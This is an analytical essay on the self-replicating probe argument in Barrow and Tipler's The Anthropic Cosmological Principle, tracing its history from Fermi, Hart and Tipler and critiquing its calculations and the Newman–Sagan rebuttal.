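# Self-Reproducing Probes and the Fermi Question in Barrow and Tipler's The Anthropic Cosmological Principle

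## From Fermi's question to Tipler's papers, 1950 to 1982

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), John D. Barrow and Frank J. Tipler examine what the existence of observers implies for physics, biology and cosmology. Barrow was then a lecturer in astronomy at the University of Sussex, and Tipler was a professor of mathematics and physics at Tulane University in New Orleans. They build on the weak anthropic principle, the idea that we can observe only conditions that allow observers like us to exist. For example, we can infer little about planets in general from the Earth's being warm and wet, because observers like us would not exist on a frozen planet.

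Chapter 9 is about extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI), meaning a species elsewhere with at least radio-age technology. Barrow and Tipler argue that such a species would eventually send out a machine able to copy itself from material at its destination, and that the copies would spread through the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. Since no such machine is here, they conclude that we are very likely the only intelligent species now in the Galaxy. Most parts of this argument existed well before 1986, and Tipler had already combined them in 1980.

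### A question at lunch

The argument starts from what people now call the Fermi question: if intelligent species are common in the Galaxy, why is there no sign of them here? The physicist Enrico Fermi asked a version of it over lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. He published nothing about it and died in 1954. We know about the conversation from letters that Eric Jones, a Los Alamos scientist, collected three decades later from Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, who had eaten with Fermi.

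Jones, in *Where Is Everybody?*, dates the lunch to the summer of 1950. Konopinski remembered talking on the way there about a New Yorker cartoon, published on 20 May that year, in which little green men carry off the city's trash cans. The conversation had moved on by the time Fermi asked, at the table, where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Teller thought that little came of it, except perhaps a remark that the nearest other living beings may be very far away, since we live "somewhere in the sticks" of the Galaxy. York remembered more. In his account, Fermi went through the chances of earthlike planets, of life on them, and of humans given life, considered how long high technology lasts, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. York thought Fermi then suggested that none had come because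 interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or because civilizations might not last long enough to manage it. But York was hazy about this last part and told Jones to discount it.

### Probes, and machines that copy themselves

In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell suggested that advanced civilizations might look for each other with automatic probes. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, credits him with the first serious proposal of the kind. Bracewell argued that the best way to make contact depends on how far apart civilizations are. Neighbours some 10 light-years apart may as well use radio. At around 100 light-years, the best plan is to send a probe that parks near an inhabited planet, picks up its radio signals and beams one of them back to attract attention. At 1,000 light-years, the delays and the difficulty of finding one another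 make contact virtually impossible. Bracewell's probe cannot reproduce, so its builders have to build every one they send.

The way around that expense came from mathematics. John von Neumann had asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself, and his answer appeared in 1966, nine years after his death, in a book that Arthur Burks edited and completed. A machine that works from a plan must pass the plan on to its copy, so it seems that the plan would have to contain a plan of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan twice. In the simplest version that Freitas describes, the machine is a box of 80 by 400 cells on a grid, with a tail of 150,000 more cells that holds coded instructions for a box without a tail. The box first follows the instructions, arranging the inert cells around it into a second box. It then copies the tail and attaches the copy to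 the new box.

Von Neumann showed that a universal constructor is possible in principle. Such a machine can build any device, including itself, from materials and instructions. A probe designer needs more than that. Von Neumann's other model, which deals with material machines, assumes a stockroom of component parts, and Freitas concedes that a star probe could not pick up its parts ready-made. Barrow and Tipler observe that human beings are already universal constructors, specialized to work on the surface of the Earth. This is a fair argument that such constructors are possible, but no single human being can turn an asteroid into another human being and a rocket. That would take something like an industrial society, and von Neumann's proof does not establish how small such a system can be.

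### Hart's inference

The astronomer Michael Hart supplied the inference in 1975, in a short paper that Zuckerman and Hart (1995) reprint in full in *Extraterrestrials*. Hart starts from the observation, which he calls Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He reasons that if there were intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized the Galaxy, as we have colonized the Earth. He concludes, "They are not here; therefore they do not exist."

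Hart knew that this argument was too quick, and he spends most of the paper arguing against rival explanations of Fact A. In response to the idea that interstellar travel is too hard, he calculates that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light, and brake at its destination, if it set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel. Other explanations are that aliens prefer contemplation, destroy themselves, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve. Hart replies that any such explanation must hold for every species in the Galaxy at every stage of its history, because a single exception would have been enough to fill the Galaxy. If aliens did visit and leave, someone would still have to explain why no others came and stayed.

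Hart then considers the remaining possibility, that they have not had time to reach us. He supposes that we send expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and that the colonies there send out expeditions of their own. If there is no pause between trips, the frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasts about as long as a voyage, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounds this up to two million years and uses it as a unit of time, which makes the Galaxy about 5,000 units old. If others exist and are still on their way, the first spacefaring species must have appeared after about 5,000 units, and we must have appeared less than one unit later, which Hart thinks would be a remarkable coincidence.

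Hart's conclusion is more qualified than the slogan. He allows that one or two civilizations may have destroyed themselves and that a few may never have cared to travel, but he finds it implausible that all of 10,000 did one or the other. His argument is therefore strongest against people who believe the Galaxy is crowded. It is much weaker against someone who expects three or four civilizations, because so few exceptions can be explained without a law of alien sociology. Hart nevertheless concludes that an extensive search for radio messages was "probably a waste of time and money".

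The colonists in Hart's paper are all living creatures. The paper has no von Neumann probes, that is, interstellar probes that build copies of themselves and send them on, though summaries often credit him with the idea. He mentions robots in one sentence, as a possible crew for a ship carrying frozen embryos, in a list that also includes suspended animation and very long lifespans. He thinks the least demanding option is a large, comfortable ship on which generations live and die.

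Patton points out in *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* that Carl Sagan had already concluded in the 1960s that a single civilization bent on colonizing would fill the Galaxy in much less time than the Galaxy has existed. Sagan treated unlimited colonization as one of many policies that aliens might follow. Hart added the claim that some civilization would be bound to follow it.

### What Tipler changed

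By 1980 several people had thought of combining Bracewell's probe with von Neumann's machine. David Darling credits Chris Boyce and Michael Arbib with the idea before Tipler. Freitas worked it out in the most detail, though he acknowledged that his design was not a blueprint. He started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's Star, and asked what such a ship would need in order to stop and reproduce. His version had a mass of about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it fuel, which was some 200 times the mass of the original. On arrival it would drop a 443-tonne "seed" on a moon of a giant planet. The seed would grow into a factory that produced one new probe every 500 years. To guess what the factory's equipment would be made of, Freitas took the annual raw-material consumption of the United States and removed items such as carbon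 black, which is mostly used in car tyres.

Freitas wanted people to look for probes. In *Interstellar Probes* (1980), he estimated that researchers had spent about a million dollars listening for radio beacons and nothing on searching the Solar System for alien devices. *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) argued that self-copying probes are better than Bracewell's kind for searches that cover more than 1,000 stars and extend beyond 100 light-years. Tipler considered much the same kind of machine but reached the opposite conclusion.

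The *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* received Tipler's paper in November 1979 and published it in 1980 as "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings do not Exist". A Catalan science magazine published a translation, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, in 1981. Tipler relies on the Principle of Mediocrity, which advocates of radio searches also use and which assumes that our planet and its history are typical. He argues that aliens enough like us to have radio will also have rockets and computers, and will eventually have a universal constructor with human-level intelligence.

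Tipler replaces Hart's colonists with machines, which removes most of the expense. The launching species pays for a few probes at most, and everything after that is made from asteroids and comets around other stars, which are worth nothing until something arrives to use them. Machines also avoid the frailty of living travellers. Tipler notes that nobody had shown that frozen cells would survive the trip, whereas a computer memory could remain stable for very long periods. If the species wants living colonists as well, the machine can carry their genetic information, synthesize an egg cell on arrival and have robots bring up the children. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, described the change in much the same way, saying that machines spare Tipler the cost of supporting humanoid travellers and the worry that the travellers might break.

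Tipler also mentions, almost in passing, that the probes would keep going even if the civilization that launched them died out. His argument therefore needs only one successful launch, whereas Hart's needed a chain of colonies that stayed healthy and ambitious for a million years or more. Tipler's argument also works if the probes are slow. His figure of 300 million years, which assumes nothing faster than existing chemical rockets, is 150 times Hart's two million but still much shorter than the age of the Galaxy.

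The whole difficulty now lies in building the machine, however, and there is little evidence that this can be done. Tipler relies on computer experts who expected human-level machines within about a century. In a note to his references, he admits that none of them mentioned self-reproducing machines, but he judges the two technologies comparable. Jonathan Katz challenged this part of the argument in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of readers' letters in Physics Today from March 1982. Katz wrote that we know self-reproducing machines exist in the form of life, but not whether they can exist on a much simpler or smaller scale. He saw no evidence that anyone would build one "capable of turning rocks into rockets".

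The letters answered Tipler's (1981) *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, a guest comment in the same magazine. Frank Drake, who had run the first radio search in 1960, complained that Tipler treated whatever was possible as inevitable. Jones, who later collected the Fermi letters, and his colleague Barham Smith agreed that humanity may well be the Galaxy's first technological species, but they found the machines "very silly" because people able to build them would go themselves. Tipler (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, replied that the comment only summarized three articles in the *Quarterly Journal*, where he had already dealt with most of these objections. In one of those articles, from 1981, he had extended his argument beyond the Galaxy and concluded that we are probably alone in the Universe.

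### Senator Proxmire

By then the argument had reached Congress. NASA was planning a radio search for ETI that would last about seven years. Cosmic Search put the cost at $2 million a year, roughly a three-thousandth of the agency's budget. In 1981 an amendment by Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin removed the following year's funding. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, reports that Proxmire cited Tipler by name and told the Senate that intelligent beings with the means of interstellar communication would have developed interstellar travel and "would already be present in our solar system". Proxmire was repeating, almost word for word, a sentence from Tipler's 1980 paper that also appears on page 576 of the book.

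Tipler's influence is harder to judge. Proxmire had attacked NASA's plans in February 1978, as CAFE's *We have looked in the haystack very little* recounts, before Tipler had published on the subject. A reader who wrote to Cosmic Search after an exchange with Proxmire thought the senator's main complaints were that a signal was unlikely, hard to decode and of little use. Proxmire seems to have found in Tipler a scientific authority for a cut he already wanted. NASA later restarted the programme, and Congress ended it again in 1993.

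### Whose paradox, and whose chapter

Gray's larger complaint is about the name "Fermi paradox". He traces the phrase to a 1977 paper by David Stephenson, 27 years after the lunch and two years after Hart's paper. Stephenson used it to introduce Hart's answer. Gray thinks Fermi doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of ETI, so using his name gives authority to a conclusion he never drew. Gray prefers "the Hart–Tipler argument", meaning the inference from the absence of alien colonists or probes in the Solar System to the absence of ETI in the Galaxy. He considers it a reductio ad absurdum rather than a paradox. It rests on premises nobody has established, including that colonizers would fill the Galaxy quickly, colonize the Earth as well, and stay for many millions of years.

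Gray is right on the main point, and the book makes the mistake he objects to. Barrow and Tipler list Fermi first among the authors who concluded from this reasoning that ETI do not exist anywhere in our Galaxy. Two pages later they print "If they existed, they would be here" as an epigraph and attribute it to Fermi. None of the three lunch companions reported those words. York's account comes close, since he recalled Fermi concluding that visitors should have come long ago, but none of the three remembered Fermi concluding that ETI do not exist. The book's only reference for Fermi's view is a 1963 paper by Sagan, whose footnote, as Gray quotes it, attributes to Fermi only the question "Where are they?" Tipler had already put Fermi in the same list in 1980, years before Jones published the letters.

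But Gray overstates his case. His evidence that Fermi doubted interstellar travel is chiefly York's memory of the explanations, which York asked Jones to discount. Gray's extract also omits the preceding sentence, in which Fermi works out that visitors should have come many times over. If York's memory is good, Fermi did see the tension that people now call a paradox. There is no record that he resolved it the way Hart and Tipler did. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), Freitas calls the whole argument a "sophism" and names Hart and Tipler among its proponents, so the proper attribution was known at the time.

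Nearly all the evidence suggests that Tipler wrote Chapter 9. The chapter describes the space-travel argument as one that "one of us has developed at length" elsewhere, and cites only Tipler's papers for this. Long stretches follow the 1980 paper passage by passage, with "von Neumann probe" where the paper has "von Neumann machine". *A Brief History of the Extraterrestrial Intelligence concept* (Tipler, 1981) had already used the chapter's two opening epigraphs, from Albertus Magnus and Pierre Borel. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler still calls the argument his own. Barrow put his name to the book and its conclusions, and neither the preface nor the chapter identifies who wrote which parts. The physicist John Wheeler calls the chapter "almost entirely new" in his foreword, but its core had been in print for six years. The final section, for example, does lack a counterpart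 in the 1980 paper. In it, Barrow and Tipler use the absence of probes to argue against the theory that the Universe has always looked much as it does now. The plan for a book was also old, as the last reference in the 1980 paper is to Barrow and Tipler, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, Oxford University Press, with the date 1980.

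## The 1986 book's calculation: from one probe to an empty Galaxy

At the start of Chapter 9, Barrow and Tipler estimate the chance that life on an earthlike planet produces a species capable of interstellar communication within five billion years. They put it at less than one in ten billion (p. 576) and derive this figure over the next twelve pages from the absence of probes in the Solar System.

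### What every signalling species is supposed to have

Tipler starts by assuming that a species with radio will also have the rest of our technology, including rockets. On page 577, Barrow and Tipler point out that advocates of radio searches need this assumption too, since a species that knew less than we do might never have discovered radio. Humans had rockets some six hundred years before they knew radio waves existed.

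Barrow and Tipler estimate, "according to the experts", that the species will need about a century to build its universal constructor with human-level intelligence. On page 578 they say that our computers, not our rockets, prevent us from starting to explore the Galaxy tomorrow.

The experts come from three 1973 publications. In one, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years for human-level intelligence. This supports the claim that a majority expected it within a century. The book also relies on Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*. But AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that a forecast credited to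 that paper appears to be a duplicate of Michie's poll, so two of the three references may report the same 67 people's answers.

Note 21 repeats Tipler's admission that none of them mentioned self-reproduction, but adds a 1980 NASA memorandum in which Georg von Tiesenhausen and W. A. Darbo claimed that engineers could develop self-reproducing space robots in only 20 years. The estimate of a century is therefore a forecast about thinking machines, but the book applies it to machines that must also mine, refine and manufacture.

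### The probe's working cycle

The payload consists of the constructor and two engines, one for braking on arrival and one for moving around the new system. The probe then looks for raw material in asteroids, comets and other debris. Barrow and Tipler expect to find debris around nearly every star, even double stars without planets, and cite the dust that astronomers had recently detected around Vega. From this material the probe builds several copies of itself and of its original rocket engines, and launches them at the nearest stars. Once it has made enough copies, it studies the system and radios its findings home.

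Each flight lasts more than ten thousand years, so the probe has to repair itself on the way. A common objection is that such slow craft would be obsolete before they arrived. Barrow and Tipler reply on page 581 that a machine able to build anything cannot become obsolete in the usual sense, because its owners can radio it the plans for their latest devices.

The scheme on page 580 for raising colonists from stored genetic information needs no habitable planet. The probe first turns debris into a self-sustaining space station of the kind the physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed. An egg synthesized from the genetic information then develops to term in an artificial womb. If the information is too much for a small probe's memory, the home system can transmit it once the probe has built more storage. For the hardest step, synthesizing a living cell, Barrow and Tipler rely on biologists who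 thought people might learn to do it within 30 years. The argument doesn't depend on this forecast, since the absence of probes would be just as noticeable if they carried no passengers.

### Crossing the Galaxy

The frontier moves from star to star. Each step takes the flight time plus the replication time, which runs from a probe's arrival to the launch of its first copies. If stars are a distance *d* apart, probes fly at speed *v* and replication takes time *t*, the frontier advances at an average speed of *d*/(*d*/*v* + *t*).

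Barrow and Tipler use a speed of 90 kilometres per second, or 3 × 10⁻⁴ of the speed of light (*c*), for existing chemical rockets. A probe could reach this speed by swinging past Jupiter, falling close to the Sun and firing its engine at its closest approach. The Voyager spacecraft are leaving the Solar System at about a fifth of that speed. To stop, the probe would reverse the manoeuvre, so it needs a suitable planet or companion star at its destination.

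They also consider better rockets. Faster probes are harder to build, so they take longer to replicate. On page 583, Barrow and Tipler guess that the best compromise is 0.05*c* with a replication time of 100 years. With 5 light-years between stars and a Galaxy 100,000 light-years across, the crossing takes 20,000 steps. The book does not work out the case in the last row of the table.

| Probe speed | Flight per step | Replication time | Time to cross the Galaxy |
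|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05*c* | 100 years | 100 years | 4 million years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ *c* | about 17,000 years | under 1,000 years | about 300 million years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ *c* | about 17,000 years | 1 million years | about 20 billion years |

Both of the book's crossing times were already in Tipler's 1980 paper. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) still gives them, 4 million and 300 million years, as the ends of the published range. Tipler was less careful in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, where present rockets take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star but only 100 million years to cover the Galaxy. The 40,000-year figure implies a crossing time closer to a billion years.

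The replication time is the least certain input. Barrow and Tipler compare it with a human generation of 20 to 30 years, with the 300 years that the United States took to industrialize, and with the decade in which Germany and Japan rebuilt after the war. All of these started with people, air and farmland. To be safe, they allow on page 584 that a probe with a thousand-tonne payload might need up to a million years before it could make probes on a large scale, and they maintain that the crossing time would still hold. It would if this delay happened only once, but a delay at every star would stretch the crossing to 20 billion years, as the last row shows, and the argument would fail.

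Barrow and Tipler say on page 589 that their conclusion holds as long as crossing the Galaxy takes less than two billion years. That allows 100,000 years for each step, of which a chemical rocket spends about 17,000 in flight. A probe could therefore spend some 80,000 years making its first copies, twice the book's figure for how long modern humans have existed. The timing works even if probes copy themselves slowly, provided the frontier moves steadily outward. Newman and Sagan dispute that steady advance with their diffusion model.

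### The price of three probes

Fast probes are unaffordable at present prices. A Daedalus probe that flew past its target without stopping would cost about $10¹² and have a launch mass 150 times its payload. Stopping there would roughly square that ratio, to 20,000, and raise the cost to $2 × 10¹⁴. Nearly all of that would be for helium-3 fuel, which would take centuries to extract from Jupiter's atmosphere. Barrow and Tipler therefore suggest, on page 582, that the species launch a slow chemical probe carrying the plans for fast ones, which it would build and fuel from the resources of another star.

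Three slow probes would be enough. The Daedalus designers aimed at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴. If each probe has that chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻¹². At less than $10 billion each, the three would cost about $30 billion, roughly as much as the Apollo programme.

The 10⁻¹² estimate deserves little trust. Daedalus was designed to fly for decades and then pass its target, so its failure rate doesn't account for ten thousand years in space, or for braking, mining and copying itself. Three probes of the same design would also share any flaws in it, so their failures wouldn't be independent. But a species could send more probes, or improve them after a failure, so the conclusion doesn't require a failure probability that low.

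The cost estimate is no firmer. In 1980 Tipler put it at under $1 billion a probe, but the book raises it to $10 billion without explaining why. The book keeps his claim that the programme would cost less than running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, such a beacon would use about $9 million of electricity a year. Tipler's earlier total of $3 billion would pay for about 340 years of that, but the $30 billion implied by the book's price would pay for more than 3,000. For a chemical probe that stops at its target, the book allows a launch mass of up to a million times the payload, so a thousand-tonne payload could need a billion tonnes at launch. The $10 billion must be for a far smaller probe, which would have to build its own industry on arrival.

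Barrow and Tipler expect the price to fall in any case. On page 172 they cite the economist Julian Simon's finding that raw materials have been getting exponentially cheaper relative to wages, with a time constant of about 50 years. At that rate, a cost of *C* falls to *C* × e^(−*T*/50) after *T* years. After 400 years it has fallen by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. The $30 billion programme would then be as hard to pay for as $10 million was in 1986, and the $2 × 10¹⁴ fast probe as hard as $70 billion. After 800 years the slow programme would be equivalent to about $4,000, the price of a home computer in 1986. Tens of millions of people could afford one, and they expect that somebody "would almost certainly" launch it.

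This extends a trend of 150 to 200 years over the next 400 or 800. It also applies a trend in raw materials to a slow probe whose costs the book never breaks down. But the argument can work without this projection, since governments have already spent $30 billion on Apollo. The falling price would move the decision from governments to individuals, which matters for the book's later discussion of motives.

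### From no arrivals to one civilization

Section 9.3 turns the crossing time into a bound on the Drake equation. In the version on page 586, the chance *p* that a star produces a communicating species is

*p* = *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀

Here *f*ₚ is the chance that the star has planets, and *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets if it does. *f*ₗ is the chance that life arises on a habitable planet, and *f*ᵢ is the chance that this life becomes intelligent. *f*꜀ is the chance that the intelligent species attempts interstellar communication within five billion years of its planet's formation.

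Nobody can estimate the last three factors from the Earth alone, so Barrow and Tipler treat every old star as an experiment. A star more than 5.3 billion years old has had five billion years to produce a species, and 300 million more for that species' probes to get here. They put the number of such stars at about 10¹¹, close to the total number in the Galaxy. No probes have come from any of them, so *p* is at most about 10⁻¹¹. Multiplying *p* by the number of stars in the Galaxy gives about one civilization, which is ours. With the values for *f*ₚ and *n*ₑ that most writers then used, the product of the last three factors is at most 10⁻¹⁰, the figure on page 576.

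The figure of five billion years comes from the Principle of Mediocrity, which treats the time we took as typical. Without such a limit, the absence of probes would prove little. If species typically needed 30 billion years, we would be alone because we were early. Barrow and Tipler also assume that the Galaxy has been about equally favourable to life throughout its history. They defend this on page 588 with evidence that the abundance of heavy elements, from which planets form, has changed by no more than a factor of about two since the Galaxy's first 100 million years.

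Barrow and Tipler do not, however, believe that our timescale is typical. On page 587 they call the Principle of Mediocrity "probably not true" and describe the whole section as a reductio ad absurdum. They start by assuming, as advocates of radio searches do, that we are typical. Other species would then arise on our schedule, acquire our technology and launch probes, and the probes should be here. Since no probes are here, they conclude that species like ours arise around at most one star in 10¹¹, which contradicts the assumption that we are typical. Their own reasons for thinking intelligence is rare are in earlier chapters and come mostly from evolutionary biology.

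The argument works against people who hold all of these premises, but the contradiction shows only that at least one premise is false. Barrow and Tipler reject the premise that species like ours are common. Someone else could keep that premise and deny that such species can build the machine, or that they all send it out.

### What zero arrivals can show

If each of *N* stars independently has a chance *p* of sending us a probe, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*Np*). When *p* is 1/*N*, this is 37 per cent, so the absence of probes does not rule out that value or values somewhat above it. The chance of an empty Solar System falls below 5 per cent only when *p* exceeds 3/*N*. The evidence therefore allows about three probe-launching species rather than the book's one, which is a small correction.

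A much bigger one arises because people have counted noticeable probes in one planetary system, not civilizations around 10¹¹ stars. If only a fraction *q* of communicating species sends probes that reach us and stay noticeable, finding none limits *p* × *q*, and the number of communicating species could be as high as 3/*q*. That limit is three if *q* is 1, 300 if *q* is one in a hundred, and three million if *q* is one in a million. The figure of 10⁻¹¹ depends on the book setting *q* to 1, which it does on page 587 by assuming that every species that attempts communication starts the programme within 100 years of being able to signal.

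The result also depends on whether species differ from one another. If a thousand species each had an independent 1 per cent chance of launching a probe, the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. This is Hart's point about exceptions, and it is a strong argument against a crowded Galaxy. With ten species, though, the chance that none launched is 90 per cent. And if the same obstacle stops every species, for example because a compact self-copying factory cannot be built, *q* is zero and the number of stars makes no difference.

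On page 591, Barrow and Tipler consider one case in which nobody launches probes, because every species destroys itself or loses interest within a century of learning to signal. If a new communicating species appears every ten years, as Sagan optimistically estimated, about ten would exist at any time. Barrow and Tipler treat ten as essentially the same answer as one, which is nearly right for the number alive today. But over ten billion years that rate would produce a billion species, and intelligence in that Galaxy would be common and short-lived. The absence of probes cannot by itself distinguish this from a Galaxy in which we are the first.

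To support the statement that the probes "are surely not here", notes 14 and 15 cite two books that debunk UFO reports. Those books provide good evidence against alien spacecraft in our skies, but little against a machine among the asteroids. Tipler admitted in 1980 that the evidence was not completely conclusive, because advanced beings could be in the Solar System and make themselves undetectable. Barrow and Tipler omit this admission from the matching passage on page 598 and argue instead that probes would have arrived a billion years ago and turned the entire asteroid belt into artefacts by now. Yet the probe on page 579 makes a sufficient number of copies and then turns to research. It could leave most of the belt untouched, so the claim that we would have noticed assumes a machine that consumes far more material than the one whose travels the book calculates. Later critics add that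 if such machines had taken over a system early, it might never have produced anyone to notice them.

### A universe with no beginning

In section 9.5, Barrow and Tipler use the absence of probes to argue against the steady-state theory. In this theory, the Universe expands forever, new matter fills the gaps, and everything always looks the same on a large scale. Most cosmologists had abandoned it after 1965, when the discovery of the cosmic background radiation showed that the Universe was once much hotter and denser. But some theorists had built versions that could accommodate the radiation, and on pages 602 to 604 Barrow and Tipler try to rule out nearly all of them with one argument.

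In 1978 the physicist Paul Davies argued that if a finite universe never changes on a large scale, new intelligent species should appear in it at a constant rate. But one of them should have spread everywhere long ago and left no room for new ones, so the rate would be zero. Barrow and Tipler extend this argument to infinite universes. In a steady-state universe, the past of any place includes infinitely many regions from which a ship could have reached it. George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit had argued that in an infinite, uniform universe made of atoms, everything that can happen does happen, infinitely often. So infinitely many species in our past must have launched probes. The argument works even without these species, because somewhere the atoms of interstellar space must have come together by chance as a working, self-reproducing probe. Its descendants would spread from galaxy to galaxy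 and should have reached us already.

Barrow and Tipler compare this to Olbers' paradox, the puzzle that the night sky should be bright in an infinite, unchanging universe full of stars. A steady-state universe can escape the paradox because its expansion weakens the light of distant stars. Expansion would also slow the probes, but a probe can refuel in the galaxies it passes and speed up again.

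This argument is in one way stronger than the one about the Galaxy. With infinitely many trials, it makes no difference whether one species in a hundred launches probes or one in 10¹⁰⁰, as long as the chance is not zero. But the argument works only if the probes' occupation lasts. If colonies sometimes die out and leave their regions empty, an infinite universe will also contain infinitely many empty regions, and we could be living in one. The argument also depends on the infinite past. In a universe of finite age, the outcome again depends on rates and distances, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) examines that case.

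Barrow and Tipler last apply the argument to a newer idea. In some versions of inflation, the theory that the early Universe briefly expanded very rapidly, our visible universe is one bubble in a larger space that is itself in a steady state. They argue that if such bubbles form, expand and collapse again, infinitely many have come and gone in our past, and travellers from one of them should be here. Those travellers would have had to cross a region only a few orders of magnitude less dense than the Planck density, about 5 × 10⁹³ grams per cubic centimetre, at which known physics breaks down. On page 607 Barrow and Tipler admit that nobody has established that life could do this. They nevertheless hold that no such theory can count as true until someone shows that life, however advanced, could never leave its bubble. That puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because their objection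 requires the journey to be possible.

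## The dispute with Sagan and Newman over speed, motive and control, 1981 to 1986

Carl Sagan and his Cornell colleague William Newman were working on the speed of colonization before Tipler published. In *Galactic Civilizations*, Newman and Sagan (1978) answered Hart, whom they accused of confusing the speed of a spacecraft with the speed of the frontier. They published a version of this work in *Icarus* in 1981, and in 1983 they turned to Tipler's machines in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". Barrow and Tipler reply to the 1981 and 1983 papers in Chapter 9.

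### How fast the frontier moves

Most later expeditions set out from colonies rather than the home world, and Newman and Sagan think a colony needs centuries or millennia to become rich enough to launch one. Their example is the Phoenicians, who settled Carthage. Carthaginians then settled ports in Iberia, Iberians reached America, and Americans explored the Solar System. They add that Lebanon, Tunisia and Spain are not spacefaring nations today.

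Their diffusion model, in which settlement spreads slowly outward as each settled region fills, has two parts. Within one system, a population ν grows according to

dν/dt = γν(1 − ν/νₛ)

where γ is the growth rate in an empty system and νₛ is the largest population the system can support. Growth is exponential at first and stops when the system is full. Between systems, people spread as molecules do in a gas. Newman and Sagan explain this with a drunkard who staggers from one lamppost to the next and is equally likely to go either way. After *n* moves he is typically only about √*n* lampposts from where he started, so it takes him some ten thousand moves to get a hundred lampposts away. In the model, emigration depends on how crowded a system is. Growth and migration together produce a front that advances steadily but slowly, at a pace set by the replication time and not by the speed of the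 ships.

In the 1978 version, colonists from the nearest independent civilization would have had to keep colonizing for more than 30 million years to reach the Earth, or for 13 billion years with zero population growth. Newman and Sagan call the results' dependence on their inputs "entrancingly weak", but assuming zero growth lengthens the time more than 400-fold. They expect growth to be low, following an argument by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. At 2 per cent a year, even colonists travelling at the speed of light would fill every habitable planet within reach to the Earth's present density in about 500 years, so any society that lasts must have learned to control its numbers. Newman and Sagan conclude that nobody has colonized the Earth because there are too many other worlds to settle first, not because spacefaring species are rare.

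Barrow and Tipler turn instead to the biology of islands. Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson's theory distinguishes an r-strategy, breeding as fast as possible in empty territory, from a K-strategy, breeding slowly in crowded territory. Newman and Sagan assume the K-strategy throughout, so a system launches nothing until it is full. Barrow and Tipler argue on pages 584 to 590 that a species exploring the Galaxy, or staking a claim to it, would start with the r-strategy and settle down later. Its probes would not wander at random. Each would record the direction it came from, find out by radio which nearby stars other probes had reached, and launch copies only at the empty ones. It could send extra copies to make up for failures. The probes would spread like a gas rushing into a vacuum rather than a dye spreading through water. Rivals behind them would make the frontier move faster, as in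 the Oklahoma land rush.

This is convincing for probes, because a machine with instructions to copy itself on arrival need not wait for its surroundings to become crowded. Newman and Sagan's assumption is more natural for living settlers who leave because their home is full.

Barrow and Tipler also argue that the choice of model hardly matters. They put the Newman–Sagan crossing time at 7.5 × 10⁸ years, within a factor of three of their own, and on page 590 they call their conclusion "essentially model-independent". According to note 63, however, that figure comes from treating stars as separate points about a parsec (3.3 light-years) apart. If the equation treats them as continuous, the time is about 10¹⁰ years, which Barrow and Tipler admit is "a number which would invalidate our argument". They point out that Newman and Sagan stand by the shorter time. It is probably the better one, since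 stars are separate points. But the result still depends on the model, because it grows thirteenfold when the equation ignores the gaps between stars. Even the shorter time is more than a third of the two billion years the book allows.

According to Barrow and Tipler, Newman and Sagan acknowledged that colonists should have reached us on this timetable. They therefore had to explain why nobody had set out.

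### Why anyone would launch

Newman and Sagan had already suggested in 1978 why an advanced civilization might not spread through the galaxy. They argued that people who had abolished ageing would have the most to lose from a dangerous voyage, and that natural selection might leave a society of immortals who preferred to stay at home.

In their 1983 paper, Sagan and Newman also argued that self-copying probes would be reckless to build. Keith Wiley summarizes the argument in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*. A mutated probe might attack its makers' home world, or it might multiply without limit and convert all the matter in the Galaxy into copies of itself. A thousand-tonne probe would need only about 117 doublings to match the mass of the Galaxy's stars. Sagan and Newman concluded that prudent species would not build such machines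 and would suppress any built by others. This explanation is better than most that rely on alien psychology, because runaway machines would threaten every species. It also turns Tipler's own premise against him, since the self-copying that makes probes cheap also makes them dangerous.

Readers of Physics Today had raised similar worries in March 1982. Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, expected cosmic rays to alter the machines' programs, and thought a corrupted probe might even return and destroy its makers' biosphere. He guessed that a society able to plan a thousand years ahead would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs, so the Galaxy could hold thousands of spheres of interest with little overlap. Benford also imagined that the first civilization in the Galaxy might accept Tipler's proof and decide not to look for anyone, and that every later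 civilization might do the same.

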